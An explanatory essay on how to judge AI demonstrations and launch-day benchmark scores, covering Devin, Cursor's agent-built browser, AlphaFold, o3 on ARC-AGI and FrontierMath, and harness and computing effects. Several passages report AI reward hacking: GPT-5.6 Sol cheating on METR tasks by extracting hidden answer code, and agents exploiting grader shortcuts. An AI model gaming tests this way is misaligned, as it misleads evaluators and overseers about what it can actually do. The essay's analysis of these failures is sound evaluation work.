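A successful demonstration is much weaker evidence when the presenter could try repeatedly and show only the best attempt. On a single attempt, a system that works 90 percent of the time is 18 times as likely to succeed as one that works 5 percent of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 18. If the presenter can make 40 attempts and show the best, the ratio falls to about 1.15, although the viewer sees the same success.

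Cuts inside a video can hide how often a robot fails. If a chore has ten steps and a robot manages each step 80 percent of the time, it gets through the whole chore without a mistake only 11 percent of the time. But a presenter who films each step separately needs an average of only 12 to 13 short takes to get every step right, and can then edit the successful takes into a video of a flawless chore.

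Twenty-nine successes in a row would support a claim of 90 percent reliability at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If the true rate were 90 percent or lower, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be at most 0.9^*n*, which first drops below 5 percent at *n* = 29. If the tester allows one failure, the requirement rises to 46 attempts. A claim of 99 percent reliability needs 299 successes in a row.

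The tester has to set the number of attempts in advance and report all of them. A presenter who keeps filming a 90 percent reliable system will record 29 successes in a row after about 200 attempts on average, and could show only those. The attempts must also cover the tasks in the claim, because folding the same shirt 29 times shows only how reliably the system folds that shirt.

Companies seldom publish such a count, so outsiders may have to produce one. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, which it called an autonomous software engineer, with a video meant to show Devin completing a paid job from the freelance marketplace Upwork. The software developer Carl Brown disputed that Devin had completed the job in his own video. According to ITPro, he found that he could do the job in 36 minutes and that Devin spent six hours failing to do it.

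Three people at Answer.AI, a company that builds software tools, later gave Devin 20 tasks from their own work. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) lists every task with its result. Devin succeeded at 3 tasks and failed at 14, and the other 3 were inconclusive. It copied data from a Notion database into Google Sheets with only a few minutes of human attention. It failed to collect an author's 25 most recent papers from Google Scholar, which the team had expected to be easy. On another task, one team member spent several hours trying to repair Devin's work before writing the feature himself in about 90 minutes.

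A system that succeeds 15 percent of the time has about a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts, so a product that does poorly in a trial can still produce an impressive video. Cognition's announcement also claimed that Devin resolved 13.86 percent of the problems in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults. That score was a better guide than the video, because anyone who relied on it would have expected most tasks to fail. It was also close to the trial result of 3 successes in 20, or 15 percent. The match is partly luck, because the tasks were different and a sample of 20 is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 3 to 38 percent.

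The trial was harder than average in one respect, because several tasks involved Answer.AI's own programming tools, which Devin handled badly. The team also graded its own results. Cognition claimed in a 2025 review that customers had by then accepted hundreds of thousands of code changes from Devin. It said the best tasks for Devin had clear requirements and checkable results, and would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. We can't tell from the number of accepted changes how many others failed, but it is a reason not to assume that the trial's results still hold for later versions of the product.

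### Varying the task

The Answer.AI team could not predict which tasks Devin would complete. Devin failed at tasks that resembled its early successes, so even an honest video of the Notion task would have been a poor guide to whether it could handle the next request. Changing the details of a demonstrated task is the most direct way to test whether a system can also do similar tasks, and it is easiest when the developer publishes the software.

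In January 2026, Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, published *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, in which Lin reported that hundreds of AI agents had worked for close to a week on building a web browser from scratch and had written over a million lines of code. The post included a short clip of the result and a link to the code, but no instructions for running it. Cursor's chief executive wrote on X that the browser "kind of works", and more than 6 million people viewed the X post, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build* (Goldman, 2026).

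Two days after Cursor's announcement, the blogger embedding-shapes tried to compile the browser's code. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that the attempt stopped with 34 errors and that none of the previous 100 saved versions compiled cleanly either. It also points out that Cursor never quite claimed the browser worked.

This apparently decisive refutation held for only three days. Cursor added instructions, and the programmer Simon Willison followed them on his own computer. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026), a comment on Cursor's post, describes a working window that showed Google's home page and his own site. Both were legible but had obvious faults, such as a huge plus sign near the Google Search button. Willison took the faults as a sign that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing browser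 engine. He had predicted that AI would produce a browser of about this quality by 2029.

The builds failed because the system deliberately tolerated small errors, according to an interview in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026). Requiring every version to compile would have slowed the agents down, and other agents usually fixed an error a few versions later. At their peak the agents saved thousands of versions an hour, so 100 versions covered only a few minutes. Nobody could run what Cursor had published, as the blogger said, but the blogger's suspicion that it had never worked was wrong.

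Lin's answers also narrowed the original claims. One of the agents had switched off JavaScript, the programming language that most interactive websites depend on, because support for it was unfinished. Wikipedia and CNN were slow but usable, while a web-based email service would presumably have worked less well. "From scratch" was too strong, because the agents had used outside libraries, including one that did part of the page layout. Although nobody could steer the agents during a run, Lin had written their instructions, chosen the models and divided up the work.

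Experts who looked at the code disagreed about how impressive it was. The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* quotes Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer, who was impressed that the agents could manage so much code but called the result bloated and "definitely not a good browser engine". Later that month Willison (2026) described a basic 20,000-line page renderer that one engineer had built with a single agent in three days. This makes the browser weaker evidence for large teams of agents. It also supports the claim that AI could soon help small teams build browsers.

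### Performance and competence

People tend to assume that a machine can do more than they have seen it do. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, explains why in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017). When we watch a person do something, we can estimate what else that person can do, because we know from experience which abilities people usually have together. Brooks argues that we judge machines the same way. This is unreliable because a machine may do the task differently and lack the related abilities.

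One of his examples is a program that labels a photograph as people playing frisbee in a park. A person who gave that description would also know roughly how far a frisbee flies and whether it is edible, but the image-labelling programs of the time could not answer questions about either.

That example is out of date, since current models can answer both questions. Language models learn from text about nearly everything, so inferring one ability from another is more reasonable for them than it was for AI systems in 2017. But the inference still often fails on ordinary work. Devin could guide a user through the menus of Google's cloud service but couldn't get past the web pages of Google Scholar, and few people with the first skill would lack the second.

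Brooks expects the problem to be worse with robots. In the slides for his talk *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient* (2025), he writes that a robot's appearance "makes a promise" about what it can do and how smart it is. A robot shaped like a person invites people to assume it has human abilities, while a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner suggests little beyond cleaning floors. He adds that a robot takes ten years or more to get from a laboratory demonstration to working 99.9 percent of the time.

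Brooks also says in the slides that newcomers think of robotics as specifying movements, when the difficult part is deciding what forces to apply as the robot touches other things. A robot that dances or practises martial arts alone touches little except the floor, so a video of a robot wiping a table or helping someone out of a chair would be better evidence about housework, even if it looked less spectacular.

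Brooks has a commercial interest in this argument, because his company Robust.AI sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids. His slides include no data on how often demonstrations lead to working products. The argument is a good reason to ask for a wider range of tasks, but it doesn't show that a particular robot will fail at them.

### A demonstration that held up

Biologists were right to believe one AI result almost immediately, even though single performances are poor evidence. In 2020 Google's sister company DeepMind entered its system AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, the fourteenth round of a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Measuring the shape in a laboratory can take years, so biologists had long wanted to compute it from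 the sequence of amino acids.

CASP's organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have recently measured but not published, or are about to measure. They send the sequences to the competing teams, which submit predictions before a deadline. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements without knowing which team made each one. The main score averages the percentages of the chain that lie within four set distances of the correct position, so 100 is a near-perfect match.

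AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, and the organisers regarded about 90 as comparable to laboratory methods. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper and colleagues, 2021) gives a typical error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone, which is less than the width of an atom. The next best method had an error of 2.8 ångströms.

DeepMind could not have obtained this result by showing only its best predictions, because the answers were secret and it didn't know which predictions were right. It could submit up to five versions for each protein, but it couldn't drop the proteins on which it did badly. The organisers chose dozens of proteins of different kinds and difficulty. The result therefore directly measured how well the system did on new proteins, and biologists did not have to infer its general ability from a single performance.

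The organisers still worried that DeepMind might have cheated. According to *"The game has changed." AI triumphs at solving protein structures* (Service, 2020), one of the assessors, Andrei Lupas, set a test using a protein whose structure his own laboratory had failed to solve for ten years. Nobody could have leaked the answer because nobody had it. AlphaFold's prediction let his team make sense of their old X-ray data in half an hour.

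CASP14 allowed human help in the category DeepMind entered, and *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper and colleagues, 2021) explains that the team intervened in some predictions. DeepMind later improved the system until it did equally well without intervention, but the 2020 result alone could not have shown that. The contest also did not show how well the system would handle groups of proteins that bind together, or how soon other scientists could use it. Biologists could try the system on their own proteins after DeepMind released the code in July 2021.

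## Checking a launch-day benchmark score

CASP's organisers chose the proteins, kept the answers secret and arranged the marking. A developer that publishes a launch-day score often controls all of this, and it also decides which version of its model to test and how much computing the model may use. To judge the score, a forecaster needs to know whether the tested model is the one on sale, what computing budget and harness the testers used, which items they counted, whether the developer had seen the items, and who ran the test.

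OpenAI's o3 shows how much the answers can matter. OpenAI announced the model on 20 December 2024 with record scores on two benchmarks. One was ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The other was FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems of which no earlier model had solved more than 2 percent. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and outside testers got much lower scores.

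| Benchmark | December 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 76% with a small computing budget, 88% with a large one | 41% at low effort, 53% at medium effort |
| FrontierMath | Over 25% | About 10% |

### The tested model and the released model

ARC Prize, the non-profit organisation behind ARC-AGI-1, ran both of the tests on that benchmark, so a change of tester can't explain the drop. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists five differences between the December model, which it calls o3-preview, and the product:

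- OpenAI released a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested.
- The released o3 accepts images, while o3-preview handled only text.
- Customers can't get as much computing per answer as o3-preview used.
- OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. It did not train the released o3 on the puzzles directly, although the model had probably met some of them on the public web.
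- OpenAI tuned the released o3 for chat and other product uses.

OpenAI made all these changes together, so outsiders can't tell how much each one lowered the score. The December scores were accurate for the model ARC Prize tested but a poor guide to the product. Even at medium effort, the released o3 scored 23 points lower than o3-preview had with the smaller budget.

The o3-preview scores were a better guide to the longer term. ARC Prize predicted in December 2024 that the cost of this level of performance would fall quickly, and it has since verified a score of 98 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 per puzzle. A forecaster who dismissed o3-preview because it wasn't for sale would have underestimated how soon a better model would be.

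The same question came up with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Meta advertised the model's high ranking on LM Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. *Behind the Numbers* (GizmoTechGuru, 2025), a blog post, reports that Meta admitted that month to promoting scores from a different version than the one it gave developers. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports instead that Meta denied using an internal version to boost its scores, and that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results. Both accounts could be right if Meta admitted that the versions differed but denied that this was improper.

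Either way, the ranking was evidence of what Meta could build but hardly any evidence about the model that developers could download. Voters on LM Arena may prefer a friendly or well-formatted answer, so a company could raise a model's ranking by tuning its style without improving its mathematics or programming. A forecaster can often catch such a substitution by comparing the exact model name in a score's footnote with the name on the price list, and watching for words such as "preview" or "experimental".

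### Computing budget and harness

ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that it tested o3-preview on 100 puzzles with two computing budgets, at OpenAI's direction. The model scored 75.7 percent with 6 samples (separate tries) per puzzle. It scored 87.5 percent with 1,024 samples per puzzle, which took about 172 times as much computing.

ARC Prize has since estimated the costs from the price of a related OpenAI model, at about $26 per puzzle for the smaller budget and $4,560 for the larger. It had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. Using the larger budget added about 12 solved puzzles for an extra $453,000, or around $38,000 per additional puzzle. The 87.5 percent score showed that more computing still improved the results, but a customer spending $26 per puzzle could not expect that score.

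Companies' names for their effort settings are a poor substitute for a stated budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) ran Anthropic's models at "xhigh" effort and OpenAI's at "high". It also capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per request and set a separate limit for each whole attempt. A reader who knows only that a score came from "high effort" doesn't know either limit.

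The harness can matter even more than the computing budget. Jarmak (2026) reviews research and engineering records in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* and concludes that many failures that seem to come from the model start elsewhere in the system. ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's third benchmark, is an unusually clear example. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, and the score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people.

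ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
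|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored higher with OpenAI's features and no extra reasoning than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7 percent run, so higher spending doesn't explain the better score.

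The right figure depends on the forecast. For comparing companies, the Standard harness is fairer because it is the same for every model. For forecasting what software developers can build with Astra, the 99.9 percent figure is probably closer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that any developer can use the features in question.

Comparing scores from the two harnesses is a mistake, and many news reports made it when they set Astra's 99.9 percent against 7.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web admits that its own coverage did this. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 percent, so the true improvement was still very large, but about 55 points rather than 92.

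A standard harness can also make a model score lower than it would in the company's own product. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before Astra's launch, describes how ARC Prize's harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI reran the public games with the reasoning kept and long conversations summarised, as in its own products, and Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra found a large effect in the same direction.

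Developers can also choose which effort setting's score to report. According to Forlini, OpenAI noted in its launch post for Astra that the scores were "the maximum at any effort". OpenAI's draft for journalists gave Astra 98.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The published post gave 99.99 percent, presumably from the slightly better run at high effort. The choice made little difference here, but it can inflate scores more on noisier tests. If six settings are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the six will on average be about 2.5 points too high.

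Another of OpenAI's edits made the older model look better. On ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, OpenAI raised Sol's score from 5.5 to 11.5 percent after publishing the post. It later told Forlini that it might change the score back, because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy.

### Which items the testers counted

ARC Prize also ran the released o3 at high effort, but the model returned answers for only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82 percent of those right, so the run showed that o3 could solve about 30 of the 100. The 82 percent isn't comparable to the 53 percent it scored at medium effort, because it leaves out the 63 puzzles o3 didn't answer.

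The other 63 leave a wide range of possible scores. If *q* is the share of the missing puzzles that o3 would have solved with a working connection and enough time, its full score would have been

(30 + 63*q*) ÷ 100.

o3's score would have been 30 percent if it had solved none of the 63 tasks and 93 percent if it had solved them all. To match its score at medium effort, it would have needed to solve 23 of them, or 37 percent.

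Using 82 percent for *q* would be too generous, because the answered puzzles were not a random sample. ARC Prize found that the earliest answers were the most accurate, and that models running at lower effort also did worse on the puzzles left unanswered at higher effort. Accuracy on answered puzzles can also be misleading when comparing models. At high effort, the smaller o4-mini got 89 percent of its answers right, apparently beating o3, but it answered only 29 puzzles and so solved about 26.

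ARC Prize kept the high-effort runs off its leaderboard but published o3's medium-effort score, counting 7 missing answers as wrong. That rule is right for a forecast about customers, who get nothing useful from a request that times out. If the forecast is about what the model could do with more time, the missing answers are unknown.

Cheating creates a similar problem, because the testers have to decide how to count a task that the model passed this way. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often on the software tasks than any other public model that METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed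 the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | |

The first row follows METR's normal method. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that this method put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released months earlier. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval in the second row extends to more than five years of full-time work.

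Counting the cheating as failure makes sense for most forecasts about useful work, since an employer who wants a program gains nothing from a model that copies test answers. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so 11.3 hours could be too low. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had supplied.

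Other agents have found similar shortcuts. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined records of 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks for cases where a test made a shortcut available, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. One task asked for an efficient sorting procedure but identified the best known solution, which was already public. The agent submitted that solution and got full marks, and the record showed no sign that it had searched for one itself.

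The researchers define the inflation of a score as

*G* = *S*(exploit) − *S*(intended),

where the first term is the score with the shortcut and the second is the score on the same task without it. In the cases where they could make this comparison, the inflation ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. Those were cases where an agent had already used a shortcut, so the range says nothing about how inflated an average benchmark score is. A language model also made the initial judgements, although the researchers' method then checked each one against the run's records.

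Many attempts can make a result look broader than it is. Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could exploit known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser, in a test environment that lacked some of the browser's normal defences. The model made 250 attempts, five from each of 50 starting points. Anthropic reported that almost every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed.

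Anthropic then reran the test without those two flaws. Complete successes fell from 72.4 percent of attempts to 4.4 percent, according to *Section 3*, a transcription of the charts in Anthropic's report. The 72.4 percent therefore mainly measured how reliably the model could exploit two particular flaws, and the 250 attempts gave much less information than tests of 250 different flaws would have. The 4.4 percent is the better starting point for forecasting how often the model could fully exploit some other flaw.

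Counting partial successes, the newer model's rate was 84.0 percent with the two flaws and 85.2 percent without them, so the lower figure does not mean it had lost nearly all its ability. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, the same rate fell from 15.2 to 7.6 percent. The newer model was much better in both versions of the test, but the 72 percent figure overstated how generally it could achieve complete success.

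### Whether the developer had seen the items

OpenAI trained o3-preview on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles that ARC Prize had published for training. The headline scores came from 100 other puzzles that ARC Prize kept semi-private. Training on the public puzzles was allowed, but a model that has practised a format may do better on it than on other unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize said in December 2024 that it had not tested a version of o3 without this training, so it could not say how much the training had helped.

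OpenAI's access to FrontierMath was more controversial because the company's involvement became public only on the day it announced o3. Epoch AI had advertised the benchmark's problems as new and unpublished. Fortune (2025) reports that the dispute began when an Epoch AI contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement.

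Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was then preparing as a held-out test. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the connection, and it admitted that it should have told the contributors more.

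OpenAI and Epoch AI had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept to it. A developer can also raise its score without training on the problems, for example by testing several versions of a model on them and keeping the one that scores best. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI's score was accurate but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before testing the model on the held-out problems.

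A held-out set of 50 problems can reveal a large effect but not a small one. A model that can solve a quarter of such problems will usually solve between 7 and 19 of the 50, or 14 to 38 percent. If it scored 25 percent on the problems that OpenAI could see and 18 percent on the held-out ones, the gap could easily be due to chance.

### Who ran the test

In April 2025 Epoch AI ran FrontierMath on the released o3 and got about 10 percent, compared with OpenAI's 25.2 percent. Epoch AI suggested three possible reasons for the difference: OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, it might have allowed more computing, and it had tested on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290. ARC Prize's list includes a fourth possible reason, that OpenAI released a different model from the one it had tested.

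Chance alone would almost never produce such a large gap with this many problems. The change of problems probably can't explain all of it either. In the later set, o3 solved 10 percent of 290 problems, which is 29. If that set included all 180 of the earlier problems, o3 solved at most 29 of those 180, or 16 percent. The rest of the gap must come from the model, the harness, the computing or something nobody has identified.

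Despite the lower score, OpenAI's 25.2 percent could therefore be correct for the December model with the harness and computing power that OpenAI used. GizmoTechGuru also says that the difference does not mean OpenAI lied. The 10 percent is some evidence against the worst suspicion about the released o3, that it had memorised solutions. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the problems, and a model that had memorised them would have scored far higher. This doesn't apply to the December model, which Epoch AI never tested.

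Independent testing doesn't solve every problem with a score. ARC Prize ran o3-preview and confirmed the December results on ARC-AGI-1, but OpenAI chose the computing budgets and later released a different model. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol as an outside tester, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report before publication. METR says the review was for confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but warns against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

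Outside tests can also give different results because they use different tasks. ARC Prize found a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but both models scored 61 on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, as The Next Web reports. Artificial Analysis soon replaced that version of the index with one using harder tasks and more private test sets.

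Most published scores have no second test to check them against. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models from leaderboards, test records and other public sources, and 98.2 percent of the model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where more than one organisation had reported the same measurement, the scores differed by more than the paper's 5 percent threshold. The threshold doesn't account for chance, so some of those differences may be due to it.

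Nobody can work out why two scores differ without knowing the settings used. Reuel and colleagues checked whether each result came with the basic information needed to repeat it, such as the output length limit and the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. At least one item was missing for 96.5 percent of results. In tests of agents, the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent were always missing.

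Developers' own results were the worst documented. The team had results from both the developer and an outside tester for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. On average, the outside testers supplied 16.6 percent of the basic settings, while the developers supplied none. These figures cover only the team's database, so some settings may appear in reports that it did not capture.

Reuel had a similar complaint about the launch of GPT-6 Astra. She and Mike Hardy, another researcher at Stanford University, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical report did not give the number of questions in its internal test of how often Astra makes things up. The result of that test was 4.2 percent when OpenAI first posted it, 2 percent later the same day, and 4.2 percent again by the next evening. OpenAI said that it had corrected the scores to reflect its best estimates, and that most results vary by a few percentage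 points between runs. Readers need to know the number of questions to judge whether a change from 4.2 to 2 percent is ordinary variation.

The scores for competing models in a launch-day chart need separate checks. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 22 of them, the developers copied at least some of their competitors' scores from other reports. They reran the competing models under one common setup in only 8, and only 8 reports included a third-party evaluation. Developers sometimes have to copy scores because they can't run a competitor's model, but the original testers may have used a different harness or budget.

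OpenAI's chart for Astra shows how unstable these comparisons can be. Forlini found that the score for Claude Fable 5.1 on the hardest FrontierMath problems was 87.8 percent in the first version of the post, then 78 percent, then 83 percent. Astra stayed at 97.6 percent, so its lead went from about 10 points to 20, then to 15. Some other edits raised the scores of Anthropic's models. A forecaster who relies on such a chart should save a dated copy.

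### Why one discount does not fit every score

The cases above show why a forecaster would go wrong by reducing every developer's score by the same proportion to save time.

| Result | First figure | Second figure | Second as a share of first | Main known change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | 53% | 61% | Model and computing |
| o3 on FrontierMath | 25.2% | About 10% | About 40% | Model, problems and tester |
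| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | 62.7% | 63% | Harness |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on public ARC-AGI-3 games | 13.3% | 38.3% | 288% | Harness |
| Mythos Preview, complete successes | 72.4% | 4.4% | 6% | Two flaws removed |
| Mythos Preview, all successes | 84.0% | 85.2% | 101% | Two flaws removed |

These are well-known cases in which something changed, so their average would not be a fair estimate for an ordinary score, and their spread is more informative. A standard cut of 40 percent would have been about right for o3 on ARC-AGI-1, much too small for the complete successes of Mythos Preview, and in the wrong direction for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it would give 60 percent, which is close to the result in the Standard harness but far too low for a developer using OpenAI's own features.

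A fixed discount would also treat careful and careless developers alike. Suppose one company uses the default settings to test the version it sells, and another reports the best of 20 runs of an internal model. A uniform cut would make the first company's score too low and might leave the second's too high. If companies learned that readers always took off the same amount, they would have less reason to report modest, accurate figures.

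It is better to adjust the score for each known difference between the test and the event being forecast. In December 2024, someone forecasting the ARC-AGI-1 score of a future o3 product could have set aside the 87.5 percent score on cost alone, since few customers would pay thousands of dollars for a puzzle. The 75.7 percent score, achieved on a smaller budget, was a more realistic starting point, but there were already reasons to forecast a lower one. Even that run cost about five times as much as paying a person to solve the puzzles, OpenAI had trained the model on similar puzzles, and the company could still change the model before release.

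For FrontierMath, the same forecaster had much less evidence, because OpenAI had run the test itself and no outsider had repeated it. The forecaster could reasonably have expected the product to score below 25 percent, but should mainly have widened the range of their forecast. Scores of 10 percent and 25 percent were both plausible, and both were far above the 2 percent that earlier models had scored.

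## Reading the launch of a new benchmark

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, the best score was 2 percent, which made o3's later results look remarkable. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a mathematician who later wrote problems for the benchmark recalls that people expected AI scores to stay below 5 percent for years. Within months, models were scoring 10 to 25 percent. In May 2025 Epoch AI flew thirty mathematicians to Berkeley to write a harder set of research-level problems, called Tier 4. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes a description of Tier 4 suggesting that some of its problems could remain "unsolved by AI for decades".

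Tier 4's launch scores were low too, but fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version of it.

### Two score histories

When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched in July 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini had the best score, 6.25 percent, according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. That is 3 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI kept private. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that most leading models scored zero.

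| Date | System | Score | Problems solved | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.25% | 3 of 48 | Original problems |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 15 of 48 | Epoch AI ran it by hand on the ChatGPT website |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.6% | 19 of 48 | OpenAI published the score |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | 48% | 23 of 48 | Elaborate harness around Gemini 3.1 Pro |
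| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 36 of 41 | Corrected problems |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 of 41 | Corrected problems |

The January score comes from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the April score from SiliconANGLE (2026), and the June score from Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

The harness explains much of the May result. Google's AI co-mathematician uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to pursue several lines of investigation in parallel and requires the results to pass a review. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 19 percent, so the harness added 29 points. The test was careful, because Epoch AI entered the problems and the system's developers never saw them. Epoch AI had also given every model ten times as many tokens per problem in November 2025, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, but this change mattered less. On the easier tiers, a budget of this size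 had raised GPT-5's score only from 25 to 29 percent.

*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that on 12 June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 41 private problems and 2 public ones. The jump from 48 to 88 percent therefore reflects both a better model and a better test. If right answers to the 19 faulty problems could not have earned credit, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 60 to 65 percent on the original private set. The AI co-mathematician's 23 correct answers would then be 74 to 79 percent of the sound private problems. This is an upper estimate, because right answers to some of the faulty problems may have earned credit.

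In May 2026, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4 percent chance that the best score by the end of the year would be at least 90 percent. Under the rules, an updated version "with comparable difficulty" would count, so forecasters also had to predict corrections to the answers, which could change the outcome without any progress in AI. Epoch AI had given some warning on 11 May, when it posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems.

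The best score on ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's harder successor to the puzzles it used to test o3, rose about as fast, from about 3 percent in May 2025 to 92.5 percent in July 2026. The scores come from different models, possibly with different computing budgets, so the rise doesn't measure progress at a fixed budget. It does show that rapid saturation, where scores get too close to the maximum to separate the best systems, was not limited to mathematics or to a benchmark with a faulty answer key.

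### Why launch scores start low

People who build benchmarks look for tasks that current models fail, because a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) advises builders to find "places where models still struggle". This is sensible, but it means the launch score depends partly on how the builders chose the items.

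Suppose a benchmark builder writes 1,000 problems and the best model solves 900 of them. The builder keeps the 100 failures as the benchmark, so the model's launch score is zero. A slightly better model then solves the same 900 problems and half of the rest. This raises the top score from 90 to 95 percent on the original pool, but from 0 to 50 percent on the benchmark. Because the benchmark leaves out the 900 problems that both models solve, its scores can make the first model look bad at this kind of problem and the second look far ahead.

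Tier 4 was less extreme, since o4-mini solved three of its problems at launch. But the mathematicians at Berkeley did try to find problems that model could not solve. *Researchers say OpenAI's bot shows signs of mathematical genius*, an anonymous summary of a report in Scientific American, says they found ten.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a newer benchmark of 68 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. AI systems had already resolved several open problems in mathematics, but any Erdős problems among them were no longer open and could not be included. GPT-6 Astra's launch score of 3 percent, or 2 of the 68, therefore covers only problems that had not been solved when the benchmark was defined.

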